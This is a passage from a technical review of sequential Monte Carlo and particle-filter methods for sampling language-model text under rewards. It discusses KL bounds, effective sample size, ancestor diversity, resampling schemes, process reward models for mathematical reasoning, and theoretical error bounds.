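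Neither route is available for a learned reward without a known maximum, which is the usual situation in training on human feedback. Zhao and colleagues also report having no exact samples, and hence no upper bound, for their strong tilt, in which the reward factor is a classifier's toxicity probability raised to the power β = 10. Rejection sampling remains valid there, since the tenth power of a probability is at most 1. A story rated 88% toxic would be accepted with probability 28%. The difficulty is the expected number of draws per accepted story, which can only rise with β.

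Their evidence for β = 10 is a single generated story about a girl whose thumb gets stuck in her shoe. The classifier rated it 88% likely to be toxic, probably because of words such as "hurt" and "cry". The story is coherent and scores well, so the sampler can evidently produce high-reward text, but one example can't show which kinds of high-reward story the sampler misses.

### A constraint that the base model almost never meets

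Zhao and colleagues compared plain importance sampling with SMC using a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The target consisted of ten-token story openings that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding exact samples by rejection could take hundreds of thousands of draws. They averaged each bound over 20 runs for each sampler and number of particles, and each run for the upper bound used a different exact sample.

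With the base model as proposal, plain importance sampling generally drew no qualifying text, and its lower bound stayed near −36. This value is an artefact of the 10⁻¹⁶ added to every reward factor to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, since the logarithm of 10⁻¹⁶ is −36.8. With this constant added, all samples in a run without qualifying text have equal weights, so the run has the highest possible ESS.

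The upper bound makes the failure easy to see. A planted run always contains one text of weight 1, so its mean weight is at least 1/N. If one base-model text in 200,000 qualified, log Z would be −12.2. With 1,000 draws, a typical ordinary run would give −36.8 and a typical planted run −6.9.

SMC with the same proposal and learned twists needed many particles to bring the bounds together. The twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer. With that proposal, resampling made no noticeable difference, because the proposal already used the information in the twists. Tight bounds in this experiment are good evidence that the sampler covered the main kinds of toxic opening, although 20 exact samples would probably miss a kind that made up 1% of toxic openings.

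### KL divergence in both directions

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far single draws from several trained proposals were from the target. If a proposal's probabilities are computable, the two divergences are

KL(q‖σ) = log Z − (average of log w over the proposal's draws),

KL(σ‖q) = (average of log w over exact samples) − log Z.

They estimated the averages from 2,000 draws each in the story and review tasks, and used the midpoint of the two bounds as log Z. An error in log Z raises one divergence and lowers the other by the same amount, so it doesn't change how proposals rank under either one. The sum of the two divergences, the symmetrised KL, doesn't depend on log Z, so anyone with exact samples and a proposal of this kind can estimate it without knowing Z.

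The comparison included two methods that train the proposal directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training on human feedback, minimises the reverse KL, while distributional policy gradient minimises the forward KL. The table gives the reverse KL and then the forward KL, both in nats.

| Task | Contrastive twists | Distributional policy gradient | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
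| Toxic stories, 20 tokens | 1.11 / 1.07 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.98 / 1.32 |
| One-star reviews, 10 tokens | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 1.04 / 0.87 |
| Infilling, 15 tokens | 23.93 / 8.87 | 13.27 / 4.90 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| Infilling, 2 tokens | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.52 / 1.09 |

On the toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL but a higher forward KL than the other two methods, as expected from a sampler that undersamples part of its target. A user who measured only the reverse KL would have ranked PPO first. The differences exceed the variation between the five training runs of each method but are modest. The symmetrised KL is 2.30 nats for PPO and 2.18 for contrastive twists.

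A forward KL of this size doesn't show whether a sampler has dropped a region. PPO's figures fit a region that holds half of the target but receives only 1.8% of the proposal's draws, and the figures for contrastive twists fit one that receives 3.0%. Both sets of figures fit small errors spread over all texts equally well. Zhao and colleagues report averages, which can't separate these cases, but the individual terms could. A neglected region would appear among the 2,000 exact samples as a group of similar texts with unusually large weights, and reading the few dozen heaviest samples would probably identify it.

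In the longer infilling task, PPO's forward KL was almost three times that of distributional policy gradient, partly because distributional policy gradient learned from exact samples in this task while PPO learned only from its own draws. PPO also had the higher reverse KL, so this comparison doesn't isolate neglect. The comparison with contrastive twists is better evidence of neglect, because PPO had the lower reverse KL and a much higher forward KL. Even so, PPO's forward KL of 14.07 nats over 15 tokens is 0.94 nats per token, and a moderate error at every token could produce that total without PPO losing any recognisable family of text.

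For every method in this task, the reverse KL was larger than the forward KL, which suggests that the proposals often generated beginnings that didn't fit the given continuation. In one example, the continuation started with "others and make them feel safe". Distributional policy gradient generated "Mia loved to help" before it, while contrastive twists generated "Mia liked to", which made the sentence ungrammatical.

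The pattern does not appear in the review task, where PPO did worse than the other two methods in both KL directions and had a higher reverse KL than forward KL. PPO might also have had room to improve, because Zhao and colleagues did not tune its number of gradient steps per batch.

A separate experiment tested whether exact samples help in training. On the toxic stories, distributional policy gradient reached a forward KL of 1.50 with exact samples and 2.48 with the same number of approximate samples from weighted draws. On the reviews, the gap was smaller, with 0.58 for exact samples and 0.69 for approximate ones. Approximate samples leave out whatever the sampler that produced them misses, as they did for the physicists' flows. Collecting exact samples by rejection was so slow that Zhao and colleagues don't recommend it for training.

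### Measurements on larger models

The story and infilling experiments used the 33-million-parameter model, and the review experiment used GPT-2 Medium, which is also small. No later study appears to have measured the forward KL of a text sampler on a model with billions of parameters. The closest work is *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), which applied SMC to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for Python programming and to 8-billion-parameter versions for database queries, planning goals and molecules.

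With ten particles, SMC raised accuracy from 21% to 41% on the programming tasks and from 53% to 62% on the database queries. To test whether better sampling explained such gains, Loula and colleagues used the lower bound on log Z to estimate log Z − KL(q‖σ) for one problem in each of the four domains, with 100 runs of each method. Samplers that corrected for the greedy way grammar rules restrict each token came closer to the target in every domain. Resampling helped further for programs and planning goals but made no significant difference for queries and molecules.

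These measurements cover only the reverse KL, and without an upper bound they compare methods but don't show how far any of them is from the target. A sampler that missed half of the target's probability but was otherwise perfect would have a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats, and if all the methods missed the same half, comparing them would not reveal it. The target gives invalid texts zero probability, so the reverse KL would be infinite if a sampler ever returned one. Loula and colleagues avoid this by evaluating each method only on its successful runs and adjusting for its success rate.

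*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) further objects to evaluation by the lower bound because the bound's error is only an upper limit on the KL, and may be a loose one. This applies to Loula and colleagues' results, since a higher lower bound doesn't prove a lower KL. The paper also objects that the method doesn't allow comparisons between SMC and other kinds of sampler. That is too broad, since Loula and colleagues apply the same estimate to plain importance sampling, and Zhao and colleagues measure any proposal whose probabilities are computable. The second objection does hold for samplers with neither a computable probability nor an unbiased estimate of Z. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* instead uses a weaker measure of closeness based on log probabilities.

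Loula and colleagues say that exact samples were impractical to obtain in their setting, but their accuracy figures suggest that this isn't true of every problem. The programming constraint requires only that a program run on the test case without an error, which a correct program should do. Since 21% of the base model's programs were correct, at least about that share of its draws should satisfy the constraint on average, and rejection sampling would then need only about five draws per exact sample on a typical problem. On harder problems, almost no draw satisfies the constraint, and SMC has the most to offer there. Exact samples from the easier problems would still provide an upper bound and a first measurement of what the sampler misses.

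Xefteri and colleagues used SMC to generate sentences with a prescribed grammatical structure. They evaluated GPT-2 Large and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grammatical match, fluency and variety. The informed proposal made GPT-2's sentences repetitive but reduced variety less with Llama 3, so results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. However, variety doesn't measure coverage, because a sampler can produce many different sentences from one part of the target.

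The task that Xefteri and colleagues studied would also permit exact samples, using the method that Zhao and colleagues used for infilling. The reward factor is the probability that a tagging model assigns to the prescribed structure, given the sentence. If the language model wrote a sentence and one then drew a structure from the tagging model's probabilities for it, the sentence would be an exact sample from the target for that structure, even with a large model. As in infilling, this would test the sampler on structures that the model tends to produce. It would not provide exact samples for the structures that Xefteri and colleagues took from human-written sentences.

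The forward direction matters for safety training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a learned proposal to find low-reward outputs, then trains the model to produce them less often. In a proof of concept, this improved the trade-off between average performance and the probability of undesired outputs, compared with other reinforcement-learning methods. But training can act directly only on outputs that the proposal finds. If the proposal never produces one kind of harmful reply, training can reduce that kind only through generalisation, and a low reverse KL would not reveal the omission.

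## Particle filters for mathematical reasoning

Particle filters for mathematics usually replace the twist function with a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to judge whether a partial solution is on the right track. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, describe the version that later papers use as their baseline. After each particle adds a step to its solution, the PRM scores every particle between 0 and 1, and the filter resamples the particles in proportion to their scores.

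This filter multiplies a particle's weight by the full score at every step, whereas the SMC algorithm in the introduction multiplies it by the ratio of successive scores. It therefore targets the base model's probability times the product of all the step scores, not times the final score alone. An unfairly low early score permanently counts against a solution here, but in the ratio version it cancels out later if the particle survives.

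### Degeneracy and impoverishment

Degeneracy occurs when a few particles hold almost all the weight, which lowers ESS. Resampling corrects this, but it can lead to impoverishment, in which most of the particles are copies with a shared history. ESS still equals N in that case, because resampling makes all the weights equal.

Suppose a filter has eight particles, each with a different first step. The PRM gives particle 1 a score of 0.9 and each of the others 0.1, so the normalised weights are 9/16 and 1/16 and the ESS is 2.9. The filter uses systematic resampling, which gives each particle N times its weight in copies, rounded up or down at random. If particle 1 gets five copies, three of the others survive with one copy each. If it gets four, four of the others survive.

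All eight particles then generate a second step. The PRM gives 0.9 to each of the five descendants of particle 1 and 0.1 to each of the other three. The five descendants now have 94% of the weight, and there is an even chance that resampling fills all eight places with copies of them.

| Stage | ESS | Distinct ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 |
| First step scored | 2.9 | 8 |
| First step resampled | 8 | 4 |
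| Second step scored | 5.6 | 4 |
| Second step resampled | 8 | 1 |

Across both outcomes of the first round, 35% of runs have a single ancestor left after two rounds. In the rest, seven particles descend from particle 1 and one from another ancestor. If particle 1 began with a false assumption, at least seven of the eight solutions depend on it.

Computing ESS before resampling helps only partly. The first value, 2.9, is a fair warning, but the second rises to 5.6 even though half of the ancestors have already been lost. It rises because five descendants of one particle now share the weight it held before.

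*BayesJudge* (2026) uses a particle filter with 300 particles to combine human and model judgments of text. Its ESS falls towards 150 and returns to nearly 300 at each resampling, a pattern the paper calls "the hallmark of healthy online particle filtering". This pattern is easy to misread, because the ESS would recover in the same way if all 300 particles were copies of one. The filter has a separate step that restores diversity, but the ESS can't show whether that step works.

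### Counting ancestors

The last column of the table contains the missing information. To compute it, label each initial particle, let every copy inherit the label, and count the distinct labels that remain. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, prove that this count adds something that no weight statistic can provide, because any set of weights is compatible with any number of surviving ancestors from 1 to N. They also calculate how many to expect after multinomial resampling, which draws each new particle independently:

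expected ancestors = Σ (1 − (1 − W_a)^N),

where W_a is the total weight of ancestor a's descendants and the sum runs over the ancestors still present. For 16 equally weighted particles with different ancestors, this gives 10.3. About a third of the ancestors disappear by chance, although ESS is 16 before and after. With eight particles and a PRM that gives every step the same score, multinomial resampling at each step would leave a single ancestor after about 14 steps on average. Systematic resampling avoids this particular loss, since it gives equally weighted particles exactly one copy each.

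A low count of surviving ancestors can exaggerate the loss of diversity. Descendants of one ancestor may solve the problem in different ways, especially if they share only an opening sentence. The count can also miss duplication, because descendants of different ancestors may write nearly the same solution. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi et al., 2026) therefore also counts the distinct complete texts at the end of a run. Neither count detects families of answers that no particle entered. For example, the descendants of eight surviving ancestors could all use coordinates while the target gives half of its probability to classical proofs.

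### A temperature rule driven by ESS

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* derives error bounds for PRM-guided filters. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how inaccurate scores affect the particles. Giannone and colleagues took 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and estimated each partial solution's probability of ending in a correct answer. The PRM's scores were consistently higher than these probabilities, and a weaker PRM's scores were further off. They conclude that overconfident early scores make the filter commit too soon.

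When a filter uses the PRM score itself as the weight, scores that are too high don't by themselves make the weights uneven. If two partial solutions have true chances of success of 0.3 and 0.2 and the PRM scores them 0.9 and 0.6, the normalised weights are 60% and 40% either way. Only unjustified relative differences between scores cause harm. Some filters use the odds, s/(1 − s), instead, and overconfidence then affects the weights more directly, raising their ratio in this example from 1.7 to 6. More direct evidence of uneven weights is that their variance rose rapidly within the first 50 steps in some runs of the standard filter.

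Their remedy raises the resampling temperature when ESS is low. At step t of at most T, the temperature is

τ = (N/ESS) · (1 − t/T),

and the filter resamples in proportion to s^(1/τ) instead of s. In the experiments, the rule applied only during the first half of the steps and only when ESS was at most N/2. In the eight-particle example, N/ESS is 2.75, so at the very start the ratio between the two kinds of weight falls from 9 to 2.2. The ESS of the resampling weights rises from 2.9 to 7.1. Particle 1 now gets about two copies, and about six of the other seven particles survive.

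The rule also changes the distribution the filter samples from. Particle 1 had 56% of the weight under the original scores but receives 24% of the places. To keep the original target, each copy of particle 1 would need 4.05 times the weight of each other survivor. This would bring the copies' combined share back to about 57% of the weight and make the ESS after resampling 5.1. The published algorithm instead makes the weights equal, so the reported ESS is 8 and the target becomes the base model times a product of flattened scores. That target may be better for finding correct answers if early scores contain little information, but the higher ESS doesn't indicate better sampling from the original target.

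A second technique, look-ahead modulation, drafts one more step for each particle and scores it. It then multiplies the particle's resampling weight by that score and discards the draft.

### Accuracy against the standard filter

Giannone and colleagues compared the two filters on problem sets of different difficulty, using Qwen models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school word problems, DeepMath contains advanced problems, and AIME is an American competition with 30 problems a year.

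| Test | Model | Standard filter | With temperature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1.5B | 60.2% | 66.4% |
| MATH500 | 7B | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 22.7% | 25.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2025, up to 12,000 tokens | 1.7B | 26.6% | 38.9% |
| AIME 2025, up to 4,000 tokens | 1.7B | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| AIME 2024, 4 particles | 1.5B | 6% | 3% |
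| AIME 2024, 16 particles | 1.5B | 10% | 20% |

The first five rows use subsets of 128 problems, so the largest MATH500 gain is eight problems and the 7B gain is one. Averages over three runs gave almost the same MATH500 figures for the smaller model, 60.3% and 66.3%, so that result is more convincing than one from a single run. GSM8K leaves little room for improvement.

The rule did not help on AIME 2025 when solutions were limited to 4,000 tokens, or on AIME 2024 when the 1.5B and 7B models used two or four particles. The AIME 2024 result conflicts with the paper's statement that the rule's advantage is greatest for small budgets. The rule should not help with two particles because it almost never acts, since their ESS is at most half of N only if one particle has zero weight.

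The comparison may not isolate the temperature rule. The published pseudocode uses multinomial resampling for the standard filter and systematic resampling for the new one. Systematic resampling by itself would preserve more ancestors. The new filter also used more computation. With 32 particles and the 1.5B model, it averaged 272 seconds per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 198 for the standard filter.

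Accuracy here means a correct final answer. Giannone and colleagues show two solutions to an AIME 2025 problem about a rotated parabola. The standard filter's solution stops after 3,206 tokens without an answer, while the other reaches the correct answer, 62, after 5,472 tokens. The longer solution counts as a success even though its argument wrongly places a point with x ≈ −1.3 in the fourth quadrant, where x must be positive.

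### The correlation between ESS and accuracy

Giannone and colleagues also report that accuracy on AIME 2025 rises with the ESS fraction, and they treat ESS as a measure of diversity. The plot in the ICML slides by Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2026) appears to compare three algorithms: the standard filter (accuracy 0.19), the filter with the temperature rule (0.26), and the same filter with look-ahead (0.29). Even if ESS and accuracy were unrelated, they would rise together across three points one time in six. Two of the three algorithms also use the temperature rule, which raises ESS by design, so the plot can't separate the effect of a high ESS from the rule's other effects.

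Best-of-N is a fourth case. It never resamples, so it keeps all its ancestors and behaves like a filter whose resampling weights are always equal. On AIME 2025 with the 1.7B model, best-of-N averaged 18.4% over five budgets, compared with 18.6% for the standard filter, 20.8% for the temperature rule, and 23.0% for the rule with look-ahead. Placing best-of-N at an ESS fraction of 1 would therefore break the upward pattern. On MATH500 with the 1.5B model, best-of-N scored 57.8%, below both filters, although it chose its final answers with a different kind of reward score. Some concentration on promising solutions evidently helps, and a PRM that gave every step the same score would produce a perfect ESS but no guidance.

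*Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, also at ICML 2026) gives stronger evidence that a low ESS is a warning. Its sampler targets a power distribution, proportional to p0(x)^α with α > 1. This is a reward-tilted distribution with reward log p0(x) and tilt strength α − 1, so the sampler needs no PRM. It solved 80.6% of MATH500 problems at 128 times the basic budget. The lowest ESS fraction over a run strongly predicted failure, while the choice of resampling scheme made little difference. Resampling resets the ESS, but the minimum over a run still reflects any low value reached beforehand.

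Prediction doesn't show that the collapse caused the wrong answer. Difficult problems could produce both. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, show why this is plausible for power distributions. With their recommended proposal, and before any resampling, the log weight of a solution is

log w = −(α − 1) · Σ H_α,

where H_α is the Rényi entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and the sum runs over the solution. Weights therefore spread apart when some candidates pass through much more uncertain passages than others, which may happen more often on hard problems. Longer solutions also give the minimum more opportunities to be low. Comparing repeated runs on the same problem would hold difficulty fixed.

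A low minimum ESS can be an excellent predictor of failure even when most failures occur in runs with an acceptable ESS. At 80.6% accuracy on 500 problems, 97 runs fail. If, for example, 50 runs had a very low minimum ESS and 40 of them failed, the failure rate would be 80% among those runs and 13% among the others. The other runs would still account for 57 of the 97 failures. A correct answer also doesn't establish coverage, because a filter can solve a geometry problem with coordinates every time and never write a classical proof.

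### Resampling that keeps more ancestors

Several papers from 2026 try to preserve ancestors without the distortion caused by flattening weights and then making them equal. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* uses Chopthin, a 2016 resampling method that limits how unequal the new weights may be. Chopthin first finds a threshold a that keeps the expected number of particles at N. A particle with weight w below a survives with probability w/a and then carries weight a. Moderately heavy particles pass through unchanged, and very heavy ones split into several copies that share their weight. In expectation, each particle's descendants carry its original weight, so the target stays the same.

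The table applies four methods to the first step of the eight-particle example. Its entries are averages.

| Resampling method | Copies of particle 1 | Ancestors left | Weight of particle 1's family | ESS afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 4.5 | 3.8 | 56% | 8 |
| Systematic | 4.5 | 4.5 | 56% | 8 |
| Systematic with the temperature rule | 1.9 | 7.1 | 24% | 8 |
| Chopthin, largest weight ratio 5.8 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 56% | about 6 |

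Chopthin ranks last by ESS after resampling, yet it keeps two more ancestors than ordinary systematic resampling and leaves the family's weight at 56%.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested Chopthin with 32 particles on three language models and five benchmarks. Oracle coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final particle has the correct answer, was higher than with systematic resampling in 13 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs. On MATH500 with a 7B mathematics model, the average number of distinct final texts rose from 13.0 to 15.2.

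Chopthin did not consistently improve accuracy when the sampler drew its final answer in proportion to weight, as a sample from the target requires. It was more accurate in seven combinations, less accurate in six and equal in two. The additional correct solutions often had low weights, so the draw seldom returned them. Voting among distinct solutions made better use of them. Chopthin with voting matched or beat systematic resampling with a weighted draw in 14 combinations, by up to 10.6 percentage points. However, the vote returns the best-supported answer, so its output is no longer a sample from the target.

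These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that the resampling scheme matters little. The common schemes round the number of copies differently, but all of them make the weights equal afterwards. A scheme can also change which solutions survive without much effect on the answer the sampler returns.

*Keep the Lineages Alive* applies Chopthin to models that fill in masked tokens. Its baseline is the self-rewarding algorithm, whose original paper cited the final ESS as evidence that the population had not collapsed. When Ahmadi and colleagues ran that algorithm with 16 particles on GSM8K, an average of 5.2 ancestors survived for one model and 1.1 for another. Chopthin, combined with a lower limit on the weights, raised the 5.2 average to 10.0. Oracle coverage rose in all 12 settings, by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points, and accuracy rose in 11 of them when a reward model chose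 the final answer.

The lower limit on the weights changes the target. Before each possible resampling, it raises any weight below 1/N of the largest to that level, which gives weak particles a better chance of surviving. With 16 particles, this can shift up to 48% of the total weight, though in the actual runs it shifted about a tenth of that.

Other methods try to recover diversity after losing it. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) keeps earlier partial solutions eligible for resampling, so the filter can return to a beginning that it abandoned. The Metropolis–Hastings moves of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues can make copies differ again. But they rewrite only endings, so they can't bring back a lost first step once the solutions are long. With a 7B model, this method reached 78.4% on MATH500.

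### Filtering without a reward model

Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, replace the PRM with the language model's own uncertainty. Their filter favours particles whose recent next-token probabilities have low entropy, meaning the model was confident about what to write. On hard AIME problems, this raised the accuracy of a single answer by an average of 6.1 percentage points compared with independent sampling.

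Raw entropies can differ so much that one particle gets all the weight, so the filter subtracts the mean entropy of the current particles and divides by their standard deviation before computing the weights. This prevents extreme collapse but removes most of the information from ESS. The log weights now have a standard deviation of 1 at every step, so if they are roughly Gaussian and there are many particles, the ESS fraction is always near 0.37. With two particles, the more confident one gets about 88% of the weight whether the entropies differ by 0.001 or by 1. A steady ESS in this filter therefore reflects the normalisation and doesn't show whether eight particles are different solutions or near-copies of one.

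## What determines the sampling error of particle filters over text

Sampling error is the distance between the target and the distribution of texts obtained by taking one text from each of many runs, whereas ESS and ancestor counts describe the particles in a single run. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues bound this distance by two quantities that depend on the base model, the target and the PRM, and then test whether those quantities predict the error of real filters.

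Their filter is the ratio version of SMC from the introduction, with the base model as proposal and resampling at every step. ψ*(s) is again the optimal twist of a partial text s, which is the average reward factor over its completions, and ψ(s) is the PRM's estimate of ψ*(s). At the last step, the true reward factor replaces the estimate.

### Coverage and score accuracy

The first quantity is the largest factor by which the target's probability for a next step can exceed the base model's:

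C = max σ(next step | s) / p0(next step | s).

In the introductory example, the base model opens with token B 10% of the time and the target does so 50% of the time, so C is at least 5. A step may be a token or a block of tokens. Longer blocks mean fewer steps, but the factors for the tokens in a block multiply, so five tokens with a factor of 2 each give a block with a factor of 32.

The second quantity measures how badly the PRM misdirects the filter. Let σ_h be the distribution of the first h steps of target texts, which is proportional to p0(s)·ψ*(s), and let σ̂_h be the distribution that the PRM implies, proportional to p0(s)·ψ(s). Their divergence is

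χ²(σ_h‖σ̂_h) = E_σ[ψ/ψ*] · E_σ[ψ*/ψ] − 1.

A PRM that overrates every partial text by the same factor has a divergence of zero, because the factor cancels. The divergence is positive when the PRM underrates some partial texts relative to others. If half of the target's openings lead to classical proofs and the PRM scores those openings k times too low, χ² is (k − 1)²/(4k), which is about 2 for k = 10 and about 250 for k = 1,000.

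### The error bound

For N particles and H steps, Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the filter's output and the target is at most

√(C/N) · (H + Σ √χ²(σ_h‖σ̂_h)),

where the sum runs over the first H − 1 steps. The table shows how many particles the bound requires for a distance of at most 0.1, if χ² is the same at every step.

| Steps | C | χ² at each step | Particles |
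|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 1.1 million |
| 20 | 5 | 250 | 51 million |
| 20 | 50 | 2 | 11 million |
| 200 | 5 | 2 | 116 million |

Text samplers rarely use more than about a hundred particles. In the second row, the bound stays above 1 until N reaches about 11,000. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for a filter with 32 particles.

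The proof uses Ẑ, the filter's estimate of Z. For every text x, the product of Ẑ and x's share of the weight in the final sample averages Z·σ(x) over runs. If Ẑ equaled Z in every run, the output would therefore follow σ exactly. Otherwise, the total variation distance between the output distribution and σ is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z|/(2Z).

The proof bounds that deviation by tracking the product of the average weights so far, multiplied by the particles' weighted average of ψ*/ψ. This quantity starts at Z, ends at Ẑ and has no drift, so it changes only because each step draws a finite number of particles. The average size of its change at step h is at most Z·√(C(1 + χ²)/N), with χ² taken at the previous step. Summing these bounds over all steps gives the theorem.

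The published bound drops the factor of ½ from the first part of the proof, and restoring it divides the table's figures by four. For exact scores, adding up variances instead of absolute moves brings the first row down to about 2,000 particles. This doesn't work in general, however, because variances can become very large while the output remains good. The two-family example showed the opposite problem, with weights that looked perfect and a bad sample. Another of the paper's examples has only two possible texts, with equal rewards. Suppose the rarer text has a base probability of 2⁻³⁰, and the PRM doubles its score at each of the first 30 steps and halves it at each of the next 30. With 32 particles, the variance of the running estimate of Z exceeds 33 million at some step, although Z is 1. Yet only one run in 33 million draws the rare text at all, so the output is almost exactly right.

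### Rare but extreme scoring errors

The χ² bound is very sensitive to a few badly wrong scores. Suppose the PRM scores one target opening in 10,000 a trillion times too low and is otherwise exact. Then χ² is about 10⁸, and for 20 steps with C = 5 the bound requires 18 trillion particles, even though losing one text in 10,000 should change the output distribution by only about one part in 10,000.

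A second theorem replaces χ² with a tail probability, a measure of closeness that comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*. For a threshold M, let Cov_M be the probability that a partial text drawn from σ_h has σ_h/σ̂_h of at least M. The total variation distance is then at most

H·√(M·C/N) + Σ Cov_M(σ_h‖σ̂_h).

With M = 2, the rare extreme errors add only 0.0001 per step, and about 420,000 particles are enough for a distance of 0.1. Increasing the number of particles, N, doesn't reduce this added error unless M also increases. When the process reward model (PRM) scores half of the target's openings a thousand times too low, the tail probability is one half for every M up to 500, and a larger M raises the number of particles needed to about 100 million.

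Both χ² and the tail probability are averages over the target. If the PRM undervalues classical openings, the error shows up in half of all target draws. A run's ESS is an average over the particles the filter currently holds, so it stops reflecting the error once resampling has removed the classical openings.

With exact scores and many particles, the ESS fraction at each step is at least 1/C, so a much lower value would be evidence that the scores are inexact, if the user knew C. A value above 1/C does not rule out any scoring error that the surviving particles share.

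### Why exact scores are not enough

A particle filter can miss its target even if every score is exact. For example, if a base model generates heads or tails with equal probability at each token and the reward doubles with every head, the target distribution has heads two thirds of the time. With one particle, resampling can only return that particle, so the output is ordinary base-model text with 50% heads. With 32 particles, the output has 66.2% heads, compared with 66.7% in the target. The error arises because the filter divides each particle's weight by the sum of the group's weights, which is itself random.

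Over 100 tokens, this small bias produces a total variation distance of 0.04, and over 10,000 tokens it produces 0.38. The distance in this example scales as √H/N, so the number of particles must grow at least as fast as √H to keep the distance from growing. The main bound is much larger, at H/√N, and Golowich and colleagues leave open how the error depends on length.

They remove the interference with a variant called SMC with rejection sampling. To fill each place in the next generation, the algorithm picks a parent at random from the current particles, extends it with the base model, and keeps the result with probability ψ(new)/(η·ψ(old)). It repeats this until it has N particles. The bound becomes

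(1/√N) · Σ √χ²(σ_h‖σ̂_h),

which is zero for exact scores, even with one particle. If χ² is 0.0001 at each of 20 steps, four particles suffice for a distance of 0.1, where the bound for ordinary SMC requires about 200,000. The constant η must be at least as large as the biggest rise in score that any single step can produce, and the average number of attempts per particle grows with η. A PRM whose score can jump from 0.01 to 0.9 needs an η of 90. As with the guarantee for bounded weights, the user has to know this limit in advance.

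Another modification can reject a whole run and start again. It accepts the run's text with probability proportional to Ẑ, up to a cap, which corrects for runs whose estimate of Z was too low or too high. If every score is within a fixed factor of its true value, the error then falls exponentially with N instead of as 1/√N.

### Filters that cannot look ahead

Golowich and colleagues call a filter myopic if its choice of particles at step h doesn't depend on scores of longer texts. Ordinary SMC and the rejection variant are both myopic. A simple example adapted from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows a possible drawback of myopic filters.

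Suppose texts consist of 1,000 binary tokens, and the base model chooses each by a fair coin toss. The target favours texts that match a hidden key, with a 60% chance of a match at each position. The PRM lags by one token, so its score after h tokens reflects the matches up to token h − 1. Every score is then within 25% of the true value. But a filter with one particle must choose each token before any score reflects that position, so it matches the key only half the time. Target texts have about 600 matches and the filter's texts about 500, each with a standard deviation of about 16. Texts with more than 550 matches make up nearly all of the target and less than 0.1% of the filter's output.

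A second particle would help, because the filter could keep both values until the next score arrives. The general proof extends the argument to N particles by nesting the delays. Information about one token arrives only at the end of a long block, and the block contains a problem on which N − 1 particles already fail. A filter with N particles can either commit them all to one value, which is a guess, or split them between the two values, which leaves at most N − 1 for each.

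The resulting theorem covers PRMs whose scores are within a factor of e³ (about 20) of the true values, with C = 2. For long enough texts, any myopic filter with at most log H/(4 log log H) particles fails on some of these problems, giving less than H^(−1/5) of its output probability to a set of texts that has at least half of the target's probability. This bound reaches two particles only at around 200 billion steps, so it gives no useful particle count for real texts, but it does show that no fixed number of particles works at every length.

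The argument doesn't apply to filters that look ahead. In the late-PRM example, drafting one extra token would show whether the previous token matched. Giannone and colleagues' look-ahead modulation does this before resampling. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also score drafted continuations, but only after resampling and only for low-reward duplicates, so this step can't recover an opening that the filter has already dropped.

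*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* instead uses a sampler that can backtrack. It keeps one partial text and repeatedly adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores. With exact scores, it deletes half the time until it reaches a complete text. The sampler can therefore use a later score to undo an early mistake, but its running time grows roughly as H² and its steps must run sequentially, whereas SMC needs H rounds of parallel work. Golowich and colleagues also prove that the partial texts the sampler visits have the same distribution as those in a filter where each particle has a random number of offspring, independently of the others.

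### Switching prompts

Testing the theory requires exact samples from the target. Golowich and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with one prompt as the base model and with another as the target, so running the model with the second prompt gives exact samples. A text's reward factor is its probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first. Multiplying this ratio by the base probability p0 gives the probability under the second prompt, so Z is 1 and the optimal twist of a partial text is the same ratio computed for that partial text.

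The error was measured by taking the absolute difference between the average log probability of the filter's tokens and that of the target's tokens, then summing over token positions and the two prompts. This sum is zero when the distributions are identical, but it can also be zero when they differ. For example, it would not detect that a filter had left out one kind of story if the other kinds had the same average log probabilities. Total variation was not a practical measure because 32 particles are too few to bring the whole distribution close to the target.

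One experiment made the two prompts identical to isolate the effect of the PRM's accuracy. For example, both prompts requested a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom. The base model already samples the target in this case, so any error comes from the PRM's scores. Each of 50 artificial PRMs favoured the same story in a different style, such as a news article, with a bias that fell to zero by the last of 64 tokens. Across the 50 PRMs, the KL divergence from σ_h to σ̂_h at token 32 had a correlation of 0.81 with the sampling error. Repeating the experiment with other stories and a weaker bias gave similar results.

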